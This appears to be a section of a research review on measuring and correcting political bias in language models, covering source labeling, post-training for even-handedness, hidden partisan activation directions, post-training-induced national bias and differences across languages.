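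Labels don't eliminate the risk of substitution, though. Suppose a developer marks all of Fencepost's posts as bad and everything else as good. Under the averaging model, the stance that follows the "good" marker is the average of the other three sources, which is 0, just as if the developer had deleted Fencepost. Unlike deletion, labeling still lets the language model learn the ranchers' arguments, and the developer can change markers later without retraining.

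Developers can also label text by source, without judging it good or bad. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents with their web addresses attached. Starting the output with Wikipedia's address reduced toxicity more in these models than in a model with ordinary pretraining. Using the same method for political questions would probably also give the answers Wikipedia's leanings.

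Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested labels on political text, but in post-training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained one model with labels that named each answer's slant, one with no labels, and one with shuffled labels. They then asked all three models for unbiased answers, using a label that hadn't appeared in training, and measured even-handedness with Anthropic's paired requests.

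The model with correct labels scored 64.8%, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with random ones. But the original model, which had never trained on the partisan answers, scored 82.0%. Labelling prevented slightly less than half of the drop in score, which suggests that developers should leave such answers out of post-training if they can. However, the original model refused more requests. The scores may also be biased, because one Claude model wrote the training answers and another graded the results.

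### Correcting the lean in post-training

Post-training on a small set of prompts can make a model much more even-handed. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. They rewarded helpful answers and, on political topics, answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. The model's score on Anthropic's even-handedness test rose from 82% to 98%. On the researchers' own tests, consistency of framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%.

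The effect on the model's own policy preferences is less clear. In one place the paper describes them as more centrist, and in another as staying within the original range. The method also has its own substitution effect, because the example answers help determine the model's lean. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, so if its left-leaning examples were more moderate than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint would be off-centre. Phan and colleagues point out that the midpoint may not be what most people want. They suggest that developers could aim instead for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who deliberate before recommending a policy.

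A correction can also hide a political lean without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Given the phrase "Medicare for All would", the base model produced text calling the policy a disaster, while the post-trained model produced a neutral description. Tam had previously found a direction in the post-trained model's internal activity that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Across 84 prompts, the post-trained model's scores along this direction covered less than a quarter of the base model's range.

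However, the direction was still present in the finished model, and earlier work had shown that pushing the model's activity along it could reverse the model's stances. Pushing on two narrower features linked to partisan rhetoric changed the base model's text but left the finished model's answers balanced, so the correction withstood some interference. Tam studied only one model and derived the direction from its finished version, so the base model's scores can't be read as left or right. If other models work the same way, the result supports Korbak and colleagues' case for acting during pretraining.

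A model's lean sometimes comes from post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their post-trained versions by asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Six of the base models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no significant preference for or against China before post-training, but afterwards it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training shifted answers about China in the direction Bladon and Bent expected from the developer's home country, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

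The base models may have had preferences that the test failed to elicit. Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its finished version, but they asked about policies rather than countries. The literature summary in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) partly fits both results. It describes base models as often relatively neutral and finished models as further left, but also notes that pretraining data already reflect political leanings. Filtering a pretraining corpus can't remove a lean that post-training introduces, so developers need to test for a lean at both stages.

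They also need to test subjects they didn't intend to change. After Terry fine-tuned models only on sports team preferences, both versions sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9. The original model had almost always answered 9.

### Corrections in other languages

A correction in one language often affects others, but not always by the right amount. Weeber and colleagues tuned models on English party manifestos, and the shift in multiple-choice answers carried over to the other four languages. But when asked for written summaries, even the models trained towards the right still mostly leaned left. A developer who checked only multiple-choice answers would have overestimated the correction.

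In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues found larger differences between languages. They gave the Political Compass Test to seven models in 14 languages, and every model's position varied significantly with the language. Larger models were generally more left-wing and libertarian, but answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often didn't follow that trend.

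A uniform correction would leave differences between languages in place. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports average stance scores of −1.10 in English, −2.49 in Portuguese and 1.22 in Northern Sotho, with 0 as neutral. Adding 1.10 to every score would bring the English average to neutral, but Portuguese would still be at −1.39 and Northern Sotho would move further from neutral, to 2.32. The scores are imprecise because each is based on only 62 statements.

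Steering a model's internal activity could allow a separate correction for each language. Gurgurov and colleagues shifted this activity using the difference between its averages for two opposing classes of examples. This changed the political slant of answers in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French without retraining. But anyone who can download a model can use the same method to push it in whichever direction they like.
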